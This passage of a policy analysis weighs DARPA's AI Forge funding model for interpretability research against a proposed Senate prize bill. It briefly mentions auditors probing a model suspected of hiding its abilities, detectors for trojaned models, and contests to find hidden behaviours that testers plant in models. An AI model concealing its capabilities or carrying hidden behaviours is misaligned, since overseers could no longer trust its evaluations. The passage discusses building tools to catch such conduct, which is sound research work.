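The best argument for AI Forge is that it commits little money to any one prediction about AI. ARIA set aside £18 million for work that it soon came to expect frontier labs to do anyway. An AI Forge project that a new model makes obsolete wastes at most $1.5 million plus its computing costs, and the next list of challenges can reflect the new model. ARPA-E's directors seldom ended weak projects, but the Council doesn't need to, because every AI Forge project expires after a year.

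Funding expires even for strong projects. Universities can apply again in later cycles, but the published rules do not describe any follow-on funding. A team that waited for its final results before reapplying would have to find several months' pay for its researchers while the Council considered the new proposal. It could avoid the gap by applying halfway through, but it would have only about half its evidence by then. Either way, teams have an incentive to choose problems that produce something presentable in a year. A tool for reading agents' logs is a safer choice than studying whether each neuron in a network has one main function, even though the answer to that question would affect every later tool.

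The final demonstration may strengthen this incentive. DARPA's first speech recognition program met its target but lost its funding, partly because it had no impressive device to show. If AI Forge's Council judges projects by their demonstrations, it could favor a persuasive picture of an agent's "plan" over a modest but accurate prediction. An independent team could guard against this by scoring each tool on unseen cases before the demonstration.

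Critics of the ARPA model worry that it depends too much on one person's talent. AI Forge has the opposite problem, because it spreads responsibility across several people and organizations: Marge is the program manager, the Council selects the projects, Riverside Research holds the contracts, and DARPA, NSF and the standards center advise on the challenges. The forum's public pages do not name the Council's members or explain who can change a project's goals halfway through. A council that votes might also reject the kind of divisive proposals that ARPA-E's directors tended to favour.

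Shared authority also has advantages. Several government sponsors could become users of the results, so a successful team would already know whom to approach. IARPA can pass on what it learned from TrojAI about detectors that failed on unfamiliar models. A council can also continue more easily after members leave than a program can after losing its only manager. These benefits would be easier to secure if the Council set the challenges and one named person ran the projects.

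Another difficulty is that DARPA expects to make only "several" awards each year. If that means six, at least three of the current nine challenges will get no project in a given year, and few will have two teams whose methods could be compared. AI Forge could get some of the benefits of DARPA's common speech recognition test by concentrating its awards on one or two challenges per cycle and giving every team the same hidden test cases.

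AI Forge's military purpose gives it specific users and serious consequences, which a general effort to "understand AI" lacks. An officer who has to decide whether to rely on a system's warning can say what an explanation must help her do. But some researchers will refuse to work on military systems. The documents also focus on operators, who need to understand a particular decision quickly, while an auditor who suspects a model of hiding its abilities needs different tools. The open licence partly addresses this mismatch, since an auditor could adapt a tool built for an officer.

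DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly true of interpretability. Anthropic already uses tools that read activations to monitor its products, and any company selling agents wants to know why its agents fail. The argument is stronger for methods that let a customer investigate a closed model without the developer's help, which were the goal of the second challenge in the first set.

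The program's stated hypothesis is that shared early-stage research can speed up the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies. This too is about something other than understanding, since adoption could rise for many reasons, including lower prices and political pressure, without any progress in interpretability. DARPA says it will measure success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and credible benchmarks. The benchmarks would be the most valuable of these for interpretability, although the partnership would be the easiest to report.

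### The proposed prizes

Congress has also considered funding interpretability through prize competitions. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Democrat Maggie Hassan and Republican Jim Banks, would require the Department of Homeland Security to hold at least one competition for interpretability and another for adversarial robustness. It would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, which Congress would still have to appropriate. That amount would cover fewer than seven AI Forge awards at the first cycle's cap.

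The senators introduced the bill on 3 December 2025, and it went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to the official U.S. Senate record. FYI's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, a tracker run by the American Institute of Physics, lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

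A prize pays for a result instead of a plan, so the government would not have to guess which team or method will succeed. The bill does not reserve the competitions for universities, so a non-profit or small company could enter without finding a professor to lead it. The department would also have to report to Congress on what the competitions had contributed to the field, which the Action Plan did not require of the DARPA program.

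The judging criteria are the bill's weak point. The department would have to consider how far an entry advances broadly applicable principles, how useful it is in high-risk settings, and how likely it is to create standards. Judges could disagree about all three. A competition to find hidden behaviours in models that testers had prepared would be much easier to judge, and the bill would let the department hold one.

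Prizes also leave entrants to pay for the work themselves. A team of 12 that spent a year on an entry would need about $1.5 million, the amount AI Forge provides up front, and might not get any of it back. Frontier labs could easily afford that, unlike most university groups. To combine the two approaches, AI Forge could pay universities to develop methods, and a prize competition could test those methods against everyone else's entries.
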